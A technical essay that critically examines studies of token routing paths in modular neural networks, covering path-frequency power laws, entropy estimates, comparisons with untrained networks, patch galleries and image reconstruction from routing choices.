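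For paths, the main alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. If the routers' choices were independent of each other, the frequency of a path through the top-1 language DNA would be the product of 22 probabilities, one per step. Its logarithm would then be a sum of 22 terms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. On a rank-frequency plot, a log-normal bends gently and can look like a straight line. Real routing choices do depend on each other, so a direct comparison is needed to tell which distribution fits better.

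A simple further check would be to repeat the count on a tenth of the tokens, then a third, then all of them. If the power law is real, the straight part of the plot should keep its slope as the sample grows and extend further into the rare paths.

Cowsik and colleagues report slopes but none of these checks. Their plots are good evidence that path frequencies are very uneven. A power law is a convenient description of these frequencies, but it is still unclear whether it is the right one. Gu and colleagues do not fit a power law and use coverage and entropy instead.

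### Coverage and routing entropy

Cumulative token coverage is the share of all tokens that follow the K most common paths:

coverage(K) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(K)

In the four-token sentence used earlier, one path has two tokens and two paths have one each, so coverage is 50% for K = 1, 75% for K = 2 and 100% for K = 3. Gu and colleagues plot coverage for their standard model and for the variant with shared routers, in which the top paths cover a larger share of tokens. Cowsik and colleagues colour each patch or word in their figures by coverage to show how common its path is.

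Routing entropy summarises the distribution in a single number:

H = −Σ f(e) · log₂ f(e), summed over every path e in the sample

For the four-token sentence, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If M paths are equally common, the entropy is log₂ M, so 2^H is the number of equally common paths that would produce the same entropy. Gu and colleagues call this number the effective path space. Here it is 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8, slightly less than the actual number of paths, three, because one path is more common than the others.

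On 7.18 million tokens, they obtained these figures:

| | Separate routers | Routers shared across four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct paths | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |
| Routing entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective path space | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |

Gu and colleagues conclude that sharing routers halves the effective path space, and argue that each path therefore receives more training signal. However, in their main experiments, they trained the standard model with a load-balancing loss and the shared-router models without one. That loss tends to raise entropy, so some of the difference may come from the loss rather than from sharing.

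### How the sample limits the entropy

The path entropy measured on a sample of T tokens cannot exceed log₂ T bits, which it reaches when every token takes a different path. For the 7.18 million tokens that Gu and colleagues sampled, this limit is 22.78 bits, a figure they do not mention. The entropy is 0.58 bits below the limit for their model with separate routers and 1.64 bits below it for the shared-router model. The number of distinct paths is 87% of the number of tokens in the first model and 71% in the second. Both entropies therefore largely reflect the sample size.

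The sample has far fewer tokens than there are possible paths, so the small fraction of paths used is not evidence of concentration. Even a model that routed tokens to experts at random would use less than one in 10²² of the possible paths.

Repeated paths are better evidence, because random routing would produce practically none. With separate routers, 916,292 tokens took a path that an earlier token in the sample had taken, and with shared routers about 2.07 million did. The comparison between the two models is also fair in one respect, since both entropies come from the same number of tokens, so the direction of the difference is credible even though its size is not.

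Small samples make entropy look lower than it is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In two tosses, the results match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, half the true value. Entropy estimates for paths are too low for the same reason, because a sample misses most of the rare paths. Gu and colleagues calculate entropy directly from the observed frequencies, without correcting for this bias, and report it for only one sample size.

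We can roughly estimate how much is missing by removing one token at random and looking for its path among the remaining tokens. The search fails if no other token took the same path, which happens at least 74% of the time with separate routers and at least 42% of the time with shared routers. New text would keep adding paths to the table, and the entropy would keep rising.

Pairs of neighbouring layers provide much firmer evidence, because each pair has only 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of experts and 7.18 million tokens are plenty for measuring those. Tokens keep their aligned expert number from one layer to the next 62% of the time with separate routers and 85.6% of the time with shared ones. These rates put an upper limit on the entropy of the full path, although the paper does not calculate it.

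In the model with separate routers, a token's expert number changes from one layer to the next in 38% of cases. Recording whether it changes takes at most 0.96 bits on average. When it does change, recording which of the other 15 experts comes next takes at most log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits, or 1.48 bits averaged over all tokens. The total is at most 2.44 bits for each new layer. The first layer takes at most 4 bits and 23 more follow, so the whole path has an entropy of at most 60 bits. The same calculation for shared routers gives an upper bound of 31 bits. If all 16 experts were used evenly at each of the 24 layers, independently of the other layers, the entropy would be 96 bits.

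| | Separate routers | Shared routers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the sample | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Upper limit from neighbouring layers | 60 bits | 31 bits |
| Even, independent choices | 96 bits | 96 bits |

The upper limits show that path use is concentrated, since even 60 bits is far below 96. But the models' true entropies remain very uncertain. The true value for separate routers could be anywhere from about 22 to 60 bits, and the true gap between the models could be much larger than the 1.06 bits reported from the sample.

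Gu and colleagues come close to this approach in their informal argument for why sharing routers reduces entropy. They approximate the entropy of a path by adding up the entropy of each layer's choice given the choice at the layer before:

H ≈ Σ H(Eₗ | Eₗ₋₁)

Here Eₗ is the expert at layer l, and the term for the first layer is H(E₁). When neighbouring layers agree more often, each new layer adds less to the sum. The sum would be easy to calculate from the measured pairs and would give tighter limits than 60 and 31 bits.

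### Where the 11% reduction comes from

Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that shared routers produce "more concentrated path distributions with 11% lower routing entropy". The routing entropy in the table above falls by only 4.8%, because the 11% figure is for a different quantity, the cumulative entropy of each token's own expert use.

The entropy of a token's path up to a given layer is calculated from how often each expert appears in it, as a share of the path. The path [3, 3, 3, 7] has shares of 3/4 and 1/4, which gives 0.81 bits, while [3, 7, 1, 9] has four equal shares, which gives 2 bits. At the last layer, this entropy is 11% lower in the model with shared routers.

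The two entropies can move in opposite directions. If each token stays with a single expert through all 24 layers, and the tokens are split evenly among the 16 experts, the entropy of each token's expert use is zero, while the routing entropy is 4 bits. If all tokens instead follow one path that visits every expert, the entropy of each token's expert use is nearly 4 bits, and the routing entropy is zero.

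The 11% therefore means that individual tokens rely on fewer experts, as expected when neighbouring layers use the same router. It does not measure how many paths the model uses. Percentages are also a poor way to describe changes in entropy, because bits are a logarithmic unit. The drop of 1.06 bits is only 4.8% of the entropy, but it halves the effective path space.

### Effective top-k and where paths diverge

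None of these measures shows at which step the paths separate. For this, Cowsik and colleagues calculate what they call the effective top-k of each step. If cᵢ is the number of tokens that a step's router sends to module i, then

effective top-k = (Σ cᵢ²)^1.5 / Σ cᵢ³

The value is 1 when all tokens go to one module, and the square root of N when N modules receive equal traffic. A step that uses all 18 modules of the vision DNA evenly therefore scores about 4.2, and a step that uses all 36 modules of the language DNA evenly scores 6. Squaring a value gives the equivalent number of evenly used modules. The square root comes from the exponent of 1.5, which Cowsik and colleagues chose from a family of similar measures. An exponent of 2 in the general formula would give 18 evenly used modules a score of 18.

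The name "effective top-k" is a little misleading because the measure describes how all tokens together use the modules. A top-1 model sends each token to exactly one module per step, but its effective top-k can be well above 1 if different tokens go to different modules. A top-2 model that sends every token to the same two modules has an effective top-k of 1.41.

The measure also gives little weight to modules that receive few tokens. If two modules share the tokens equally, the value is 1.41. If they split them 90 to 10, it is only 1.02, so the value can be close to 1 even when a tenth of the tokens take a different route.

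In the vision DNAs, effective top-k is higher near the output, as expected when the early routers hardly distinguish between patches. Even a value of 2.5, the highest label on the plot's axis, would equal only about six evenly used modules. The vision models with separate attention and MLP modules follow the same pattern.

Language models are less consistent than vision models. The top-1 and top-2 language DNAs differ from each other in the early steps, and neither follows the vision models' trend. However, the top-2 language DNA that learned to skip 30% of its computation sends most tokens the same way in the first few steps. Tokens in these networks therefore often share a path at the start, but not always.

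Steps at which all tokens go to the same module add nothing to the routing entropy, so effective top-k helps locate the steps that make the paths vary. But it cannot replace counting whole paths. Suppose two modules each receive half the tokens at two consecutive steps. There are two paths if every token stays with its module and four if half the tokens in each module switch to the other, but effective top-k is 1.41 at both steps in either case.

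## Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

An untrained DNA has random weights, but its routers still send every token to some module at every step, so a researcher can log its paths in the same format as those of a trained one. Cowsik and colleagues counted the paths of untrained image and text models and found a power law with a slope of −1 in both, a result they describe as surprising.

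An untrained network's path ranking has the same general shape as a trained network's, so the shape alone is not evidence of learning. That evidence has to come from a difference between the two networks, either in how path frequencies fall down the ranking or in which tokens share a path.

### The gap between −1 and −1.2

In the language model, the slope is −1 before training and −1.2 after. If the difference is real, training moved tokens from rare paths to common ones.

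That could happen because the network learned to treat many tokens alike, or because a few modules received more tokens early in training and then a growing share of them, since these models had no load-balancing loss to prevent it. The slope alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Cowsik and colleagues give each slope as a single number, without an error bar or the range of ranks used in the fit. An untrained network is one random draw. If ten draws had slopes between −0.95 and −1.05, a value of −1.2 would stand out, but if they ranged from −0.8 to −1.3, it would not. Testing ten or twenty untrained networks takes little compute because they need no training. Repeating the training takes much more, but without repeats it is unclear how much the trained slope varies from run to run. Both networks also need to process the same tokens, and the fits need to cover the same ranks.

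The comparison also uses only one pair of models, because the paper states a trained slope only for the main top-1 language model. For the trained top-1 language model with separate attention and MLP modules, the rough estimate in the previous section was −1.0. That is the same as the slope of the untrained model in the comparison, although the untrained slope of the separate-module design is unknown. So far, this is only weak evidence that training makes the distribution steeper.

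### Why random routing can give a slope of −1

Random weights might have produced any slope, so the value of −1 needs explaining. One possible explanation, which Cowsik and colleagues do not give, comes from statistical physics. In *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, Mora and Bialek (2010) show how the rank-frequency plot of a large system depends on the number of states at each level of probability. Their examples are proteins, neurons and flocks of birds, but the argument also applies to paths.

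Write the probability of a path as e^(−x), so that common paths have a small x and rare paths a large one. Suppose that e^(S(x)) paths have a probability close to e^(−x). S(x) is then the logarithm of the number of paths at that level. The slope follows in three steps:

1. The rank of a path is the number of paths that are at least as common. When the number of paths grows quickly with x, most of these have nearly the same probability as the path itself, so ln r ≈ S(x).
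2. On logarithmic axes, the path sits at height −x and horizontal position S(x). A small increase dx moves the point down by dx and to the right by S′(x) dx. The local slope is therefore −1/S′(x).
3. All the paths at level x together carry a share of tokens proportional to e^(S(x)) · e^(−x) = e^(S(x) − x). This share is largest where S′(x) = 1.

The slope is therefore −1 at the level where most sampled tokens lie. This holds for any smooth distribution over a very large number of paths whose token share peaks in this way, whether or not it is a power law. In an exact power law, S′(x) has the same value at every x, which Mora and Bialek consider very unusual. More commonly, S′(x) falls as x grows, so the plot starts shallow, passes through −1 near the typical paths and then gets steeper.

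A small example shows the bend. Take ten steps with two modules each, and suppose that every step independently sends a token to the first module with probability 0.7 and to the second with probability 0.3. There are 1,024 possible paths, and their probabilities depend only on how often they use the second module:

| Uses of second module | Number of paths | Probability of each | Last rank in group | Share of tokens | Slope from row above |
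|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0282 | 1 | 2.8% | |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0121 | 11 | 12.1% | −0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0052 | 56 | 23.3% | −0.52 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0022 | 176 | 26.7% | −0.74 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.00095 | 386 | 20.0% | −1.08 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.00041 | 638 | 10.3% | −1.69 |

The typical token uses the second module three times, and the slope passes through −1 just beyond that row. A line from rank 56 to rank 638 has a slope of −1.04, similar to the DNA result, while a line from rank 1 to rank 176 has a slope of −0.49. Both lines come from the same ten coin tosses, and neither indicates a power law.

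With only ten steps, the bend is easy to see. The plot's slope stays close to −1 over a wider range when x varies more between tokens. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then S′(x) = 1 − (x − μ)/σ², and the slope stays between −0.8 and −1.25 while x changes by 0.45σ². For 22 steps with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this range covers only a factor of about 4 in path frequency. Less even choices widen this range. If each of the 22 steps splits its tokens among four modules in the proportions 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, it covers a factor of about 400.

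The plot of a log-normal distribution can therefore look straight, with a slope near −1, over a considerable range. A limited sample makes the departure from a straight line easier to miss. *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) points out that in a sample of M observations the logarithms of the frequencies can vary by at most log M, so an apparently straight relation is no surprise.

If this explanation is correct, the untrained DNAs' slope should get steeper further down the ranking. A sample too small to reach the typical paths should show only the shallow part of the curve.

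### Routers that read the same token

The choices real routers make along a path are not independent, because all the hidden states on the path come from the same token. The choice at one step therefore helps predict the choice at the next, and this dependence can make a slope near −1 more likely.

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, simulated 200 two-valued units that did not interact but all responded to one hidden variable. Zipf's law is a power law with a slope of −1, best known from the frequencies of words. When the system's states were ranked by frequency, a line through ranks 100 to 1,000 had a slope of −1.012. Adding random interactions between the units gave −1.011. Neither result required tuning, but the hidden variable does have to vary enough. In a calculation for 100 units, a very narrow spread in that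 variable made all states almost equally likely.

An earlier study of immune cells, *Maximum entropy models for antibody diversity* (2009), argued that Zipf's law could not emerge from units that don't interact. A shared input avoids this objection because it makes the units' values depend on each other without direct interaction.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, show why a shared variable has such a large effect. With n independent choices, the variance of x grows in proportion to n. If all the choices depend on one variable, the variance can grow in proportion to n², so a straight line can extend over a much wider range of x. Their example of a hidden variable is part of speech. Determiners such as "the" are few and common, while nouns are numerous and mostly rare. Neither group follows Zipf's law by itself, but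 the mixture does. Part of speech accounts for 58% of the variance in the words' log-probabilities.

In an untrained DNA, the obvious shared variable is the token's hidden state when it leaves the backbone. This state probably changes little over the routed steps. The update rule multiplies each module's change by the router's probability, and routers with small random weights tend to give all modules similar probabilities. In a model with 36 modules, even the highest probability may not be far above 1/36. Each step would then move the hidden state only a few per cent of the way towards the module's output, and all 22 routers would receive almost the same vector. Cowsik and colleagues do not report these probabilities, but they would be easy to log.

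For text, word frequency may be an even simpler explanation of the power law. If an untrained network sent every occurrence of a word along the same path, and no two words shared a path, the ranking of paths would be identical to the ranking of words, which already has a slope of about −1. Real untrained routing can't be quite this simple, because hidden states also contain information about position and context. Still, plotting token frequencies next to path frequencies would show how much of the power law comes directly from the text. Images have no vocabulary, so the vision result needs a different shared variable, perhaps the brightness or contrast of a patch.

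Other work treats paths as trajectories of a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. In *Zipf and non-Zipf laws for homogeneous Markov chain*, Bochkarev and Lerner (2012) study chains that move between states until they reach a final one. For example, a monkey typing at random completes a word when it hits the space bar. They prove that trajectory frequencies decay roughly as a power law if some state lies on two different loops, because the chain can then produce ever longer trajectories in many ways. The slope is always steeper than −1. In one example, with two states and transition probabilities of 1/2, it is about −1.44.

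This theorem does not explain the DNA result, because DNA paths have a fixed number of steps. If each combination of step and module counts as a state, the chain can never return to a state it has left, and the theorem implies only that the number of trajectories is finite. *Rank distributions of words in additive many-step Markov chains* covers sequences of fixed length. It reports a power law with an exponent of about one when the sequences are no longer than roughly the distance over which symbols are correlated, and attributes the law to those correlations. This fits the idea that dependence between routers matters more than the number of steps.

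### What untrained paths group together

The other possible difference is in which tokens share a path. Trained image paths tend to collect patches with a recognisable common feature, such as an edge or a type of object. Cowsik and colleagues found that an untrained vision DNA also groups patches. Patches that share a path in the untrained network are nearly identical, but the resemblance is superficial.

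Patches grouped by path look more alike in the untrained network than in the trained one, so scoring paths by visual similarity could well rank the untrained network higher. A better sign of learning is a group whose patches look different from each other but belong together for some other reason.

Cowsik and colleagues attribute the groups in the untrained network to critical initialisation. If a deep network's random weights are too small, its layers pull all inputs together until even different patches have almost the same hidden state. If the weights are too large, small differences grow from layer to layer until nearly identical patches have very different hidden states. At a critical point between these regimes, similar inputs stay similar and different ones stay different through many layers. The paper cites Schoenholz and colleagues (2016) for this effect.

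The DNAs start with weights drawn from a truncated bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the update rule to keep signals and gradients stable, and they write that their models begin at criticality. They believe this is linked to the path groups but do not test the link. One could test it by making the initial weights several times larger and counting again. If they are right, near-identical patches should then scatter over different ribbons.

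Similar hidden states lead to similar paths only if the routers treat them alike, and a random linear router usually does. At a step with two modules, the router multiplies the hidden state h by two random rows, w₁ and w₂, and picks the module with the larger result. Its choice therefore depends on the sign of (w₁ − w₂) · h. This means a random plane through the origin divides the space of hidden states in two, and all states on one side go to the same module.

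If the angle between two hidden states is θ, a random plane passes between them with probability θ/180°. They therefore go to the same module with probability 1 − θ/180°. If the hidden states barely change and the S routers are independent of each other, the probability that two tokens share a whole path is

(1 − θ/180°)^S

| Angle between hidden states | Same path after 6 steps | Same path after 11 steps |
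|---|---|---|
| 1° | 97% | 94% |
| 10° | 71% | 53% |
| 45° | 18% | 4% |
| 90° | 1.6% | 0.05% |

Computer scientists call the same construction locality-sensitive hashing and use it to find near-duplicates in large collections without comparing every pair. A path through an untrained network is in effect such a hash. Having 18 modules per step instead of two adds boundaries between choices, which makes the test for similarity stricter. We would expect such a network to put near-identical patches on one ribbon without any learning.

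The paper's trained and untrained galleries are not a matched comparison. The untrained gallery shows ribbons from a top-2 model, while the main trained gallery shows paths from a top-1 model. Ribbons are harder to match than paths, so patches that share a ribbon would be more alike than patches that share a path, even within a single network. The appendix includes ribbons from a trained top-2 vision model, but that model has separate attention and MLP modules.

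The number of steps that separate patches may also differ. In the trained top-1 model, mainly the last six routers separate them, while an untrained network may use all eleven. As the table shows, fewer effective steps produce looser groups, which alone could make trained groups look more varied. A fair comparison would use the same design, the same k and groups of similar size. The reported difference in content is plausible, but it is not yet clear how much of it comes from training.

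### Random networks in other interpretability research

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether methods that highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced essentially the same maps with trained and random weights. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were randomized.

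They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that a network could fit its training images only by memorising them. A method that explains the relation between images and labels should give different maps for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. Yet the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with positive and negative values kept apart, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures similar to those of some of the methods. Path galleries carry the same risk, because readers judge by eye whether the patches seem to belong together.

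Failing such a test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks constructed so that each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one on ImageNet alone might mislead for the same reason.

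More recent work concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often rate a feature by having a language model describe it from examples and then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions:

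- the trained model
- the model at its original random initialisation
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise as its embedding

The random models often scored close to the trained model, particularly at larger sizes, while the control scored near chance. Random transformers evidently preserve enough of text's structure to produce features that a language model can describe.

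Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over distinct tokens. A feature that responds only to "is" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "is", "are", "was" and "were" has 2 bits. In the trained model, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

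The same calculation would work for paths. If untrained paths mostly collect repeats of one word and trained paths collect different words with a similar role, the trained paths should have higher token entropy. But a group of random tokens also has high entropy, as did the noise control, so the measure would need to be combined with a test of whether the words are related.

Randomising only part of a system can be just as informative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze some components of sparse autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In the more realistic setting using artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs found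 only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The closest equivalent for paths is to freeze random routers and train the modules around them, which tests whether learned routing improves the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets these cases in a statistical framework. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper demonstrates a similar effect in a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could partly predict from the random network's hidden states whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. The paper recommends testing every finding against randomised versions of the network, but describes this as a minimum requirement, since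 several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

### Baselines for a path study

Since an untrained network is only one possible comparison, a careful study of paths would run several. Each preserves some properties of the original data or network and removes others:

| Comparison | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks with different random weights | Design and data | The pattern needs no training |
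| Each layer's choices shuffled across tokens | Traffic to each module at each step | Uneven traffic alone produces the path ranking |
| Groups based on token identity or raw pixels | The visible content of the input | Paths only repeat what is plain from the input |
| A second training run with a new seed | Design, data and training method | The groups are an accident of one run |

Training changes the size of a network's weights, so some of the untrained networks should have weights redrawn at the trained size, as in the study by Heap and colleagues. Otherwise a difference in paths could come from the size of the weights rather than from what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one block, or using checkpoints from partway through training. The checkpoints would show when the path groups change and whether the slope changes at the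 same time.

With several untrained networks, the comparison becomes a simple significance test. If b out of m untrained networks score at least as high as the trained one on some measure, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 19 untrained networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The researcher has to choose the measure and the paths to inspect beforehand, because among thousands of paths, a few will seem to have a theme by chance.

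Shuffling needs no new network. For each step separately, the researcher randomly reassigns the logged choices among the tokens. In the four-token example from the first section, step 1 would still send two tokens to module 2 and two to module 3, but "The" and the full stop might no longer share a path. If the shuffled paths have the same slope as the real ones, uneven traffic at each step is enough to explain that slope. If the real paths are more concentrated, the choices at different steps depend on each other. An untrained network could show such dependence too, so the researcher has to run the shuffle on both networks.

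A second kind of shuffle randomly reassigns whole paths among the tokens, instead of shuffling each choice separately. Each path keeps its exact frequency, so the shuffle produces random groups of tokens that are the same sizes as the real ones. Giving people a mix of real and random groups, without saying which is which, would show how often they find a common theme where there isn't one.

Grouping tokens by their input alone is probably the hardest baseline to beat. For text, this means grouping all occurrences of the same token. For images, it means clustering patches by their raw pixels, with about as many clusters as there are paths. A path of flat blue patches adds little if pixel clustering finds the same group. Paths add something when they group inputs that look different, or when they separate occurrences of the same word by its meaning in context. An untrained network may also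 separate some occurrences of a word, because its hidden states depend on context and position, so this result should also be compared with an untrained network's.

Paths cannot be matched by module number across two training runs, because module 7 in one run has no connection with module 7 in another. The researcher instead takes pairs of tokens that share a path in the first run and checks how often they also share one in the second. Some agreement is certain even without learning, since two untrained networks with different weights will each send near-identical patches along a shared path. Agreement between two trained networks is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement between two untrained ones, or extends to tokens that do not already look alike.

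## Reading the paths of image patches

The simplest way to find out what the patches on a path have in common is to look at them. Cowsik and colleagues did this for their top-1 vision DNA and also generated new images to fit a network's routing choices. From both kinds of evidence, they conclude that the vision models essentially learn to segment pictures into objects and background.

### Galleries of patches

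Cowsik and colleagues collected the paths of all 9.8 million patches in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then chose a path and displayed 60 random patches that had taken it. Their main figure shows four such galleries:

| Path rank | What the patches show |
|---|---|
| 5 | Edges |
| 15 | Flat areas of colour |
| 775 | Brass instruments |
| 941 | Puzzle pieces |

Patches on common paths tend to share a general feature but come from very different images, while patches on rare paths tend to come from images that look alike. The paper calls the first kind of similarity high-level and the second low-level. This reverses the usual convention, in which edges are low-level and objects are high-level. Most of these findings reportedly also hold for the models with separate attention and MLP modules.

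Simple arithmetic explains half of this tendency. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, one of which is jigsaw puzzles. The 50 jigsaw puzzle images contain 9,800 patches, or 0.1% of the total, so a path that took only patches from them could never be among the most common. Edges and flat areas occur in almost every photograph. But a rare path could just as well hold an arbitrary mixture of patches, so the brass instruments and puzzle pieces are the more interesting result.

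Sixty random patches are a reasonable sample of one path. If all 60 show an edge, probably no more than 5% of the path's patches lack one, because if more did, the chance of drawing 60 patches that all show an edge would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The choice of paths is the weak point, because four galleries can't show how many of the other paths have a theme. There is also no score for how well the patches fit together, and no test with raters who don't know which patches share a path.

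The galleries would be more informative if they also showed how often the feature occurs in patches from the whole dataset and how many different photographs each gallery draws on. An edge in every patch of a gallery means less if half of all patches in the dataset contain one. A single photograph of a jigsaw could supply all 60 puzzle patches, which would then look alike simply because they came from the same photograph.

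A theme that fits every patch can also be the wrong description. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small image networks whose router sends each whole image to two of 4, 8 or 16 experts. On a test set with ten classes, one expert seemed to specialise in deer. They then bypassed the router and ran that expert on THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. It responded most strongly to images with a grainy, finely detailed texture, which the deer photographs happened to have. Similarly, the brass-instrument path could be a path for shiny curved metal, and testing it on pictures of taps and car bumpers would help to tell which description is right.

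### Path frequency drawn over the image

The galleries show patches apart from the images they came from. To show them in context, Cowsik and colleagues lay a grid over the whole image and colour it by path coverage. In images with a clearly defined object, the object and the background get different colours, and a separate group of patches follows the boundary between them.

Earlier work on MoE image models found something similar for single experts. *Residual Mixture of Experts* (2022) maps the patches sent to the four busiest experts in one layer and shows that foreground and background patches go to different experts. *ViMoE* (2024) compares each patch's expert with human-drawn labels, layer by layer. But the networks in these comparisons were trained for segmentation or object detection, which directly rewards locating objects. The DNA learned only from one class label per image, so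 a division into objects would be more notable.

The overlay is suggestive, but it has two weaknesses. First, the colour shows only how common a path is. The paths at ranks 500 and 501 have almost the same colour even if they share no modules, so an area of uniform colour may contain many different paths. Second, the pattern could come from simple properties of the image. A sky is smooth, a bird has texture, and the line between them has strong contrast, so a map of the contrast within each patch would separate the same three regions without a neural network. Like the saliency maps in the previous section, the overlay needs a comparison with an edge detector.

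Other evidence suggests that routing does not reliably follow objects by itself. *Guiding the Experts* (2025) adds a training loss to Soft MoE, a design in which each expert processes weighted mixtures of all the patches. The loss rewards the router for giving more weight to foreground patches, which makes the experts more diverse and specialised. Such a loss would help little if the routing already matched the foreground closely.

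### How to reconstruct an image from its routing choices

Galleries depend on whatever the validation set happens to contain. For a method that doesn't, Cowsik and colleagues adapted activation maximisation, which changes an image little by little until some part of a network responds strongly to it. The usual target is a neuron. Here, the target is the set of routing choices that the network made for a real photograph:

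1. Run the photograph through the trained network and save the modules that the router chose for every patch at every step.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Run the new image and add up the probabilities that the routers give to the saved choices.
4. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect this sum, and adjust the pixels to increase it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of 2,048 rounds. The network's weights never change.

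The sum for the first S steps is

O_S = Σₛ Σₜ Σᵢ ρᵢ(s, t)

Here s runs from 1 to S, t runs over the 196 patches, i runs over the modules that the router originally chose for patch t at step s, and ρᵢ(s, t) is the probability that the router now assigns to module i. The chosen modules' probabilities add up to at most one for each patch and step, so O₁₀ can't exceed 196 × 10 = 1,960. The sum covers only the early choices when S is small, and nearly the whole path of every patch when S = 10.

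The paper uses Bayes' rule to explain what the result means. If ρᵢ is the probability P(i | x) of choice i given the image x, then P(i | x) = P(x | i) P(i) / P(x). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

∇ρᵢ = ρᵢ (∇ log P(x | i) − ∇ log P(x))

P(i) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. Each adjustment therefore moves the image towards those typical of the choice and away from those that are common in general. Cowsik and colleagues describe the result as the image most likely to lead to the original choices.

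The image that makes the router's choices most probable can differ from the most likely image among those with the same choices. Suppose the router assigns a choice a probability of 0.9 for image A and 0.6 for image B, but images like B are a thousand times more common. The procedure selects A because its probability is higher. Yet if the router picked at random with these probabilities, images like B would outnumber images like A by 667 to 1 among those for which it made this choice. Reconstructions can therefore exaggerate whatever the router responds to.

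Since the formula subtracts log P(x), nothing in it makes the image look natural. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation without further constraints produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. They also got worse images of output classes when they maximised probabilities instead of raw scores, probably because the easiest way to raise one probability is to make the alternatives less likely. The DNA objective also uses probabilities, though the paper notes that raw scores could replace them.

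Cowsik and colleagues add several constraints, or regularisers, most of which come from Olah and colleagues and from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022):

- They describe the image as a sum of waves and scale each wave by roughly one over its frequency, which favours broad shapes over fine detail. A further adjustment imitates the way colours vary together in natural images.
- In every round, they shift the image by up to 6 pixels, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, resize it by up to 10%, change its colours at random and add noise. The noise fades to zero by the end.
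- A penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels makes the image smoother.

These constraints are necessary, but they can create structure that did not come from the routing. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum on which stronger regularisation gives more realistic images but also a greater risk of misleading correlations. The DNA regularisers are in the middle of this spectrum, since they contain no pictures of birds or dogs but favour smooth shapes and soft gradients.

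### What appears at each step

The main figure shows reconstructions of three images (bell peppers, a hummingbird and a Welsh springer spaniel) for values of S up to 10. Reconstructions from the choices at steps 1 to 3 contain mainly edges. Steps 4 to 6 add patches of light and dark. A recognisable object suddenly appears at step 7, and the remaining steps refine details such as texture and the arrangement of an animal's parts. The final images show three peppers in the right places, a clear bird against a grassy background, and a dog.

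Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the routers respond to increasingly complex features. This holds only partly for the top-1 model, on which the galleries are based. Its early routing hardly varies, so its early reconstructions show no edges or other low-level features. Those features do appear with the top-2 model. The sudden change at step 7 is better supported because it occurs in both models.

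Some of the progression also comes from the method. O₁₀ includes every choice in O₃ plus those of seven more steps, so the later images would match the original better even if all routers responded to equally simple features. To address this, the appendix also includes images made by maximising the choices of one step at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression in ordinary dense vision transformers, which have no routers, from colours and lines in early layers to objects and other concepts in later ones. The routers take hidden states as input, so their choices should follow the same order.

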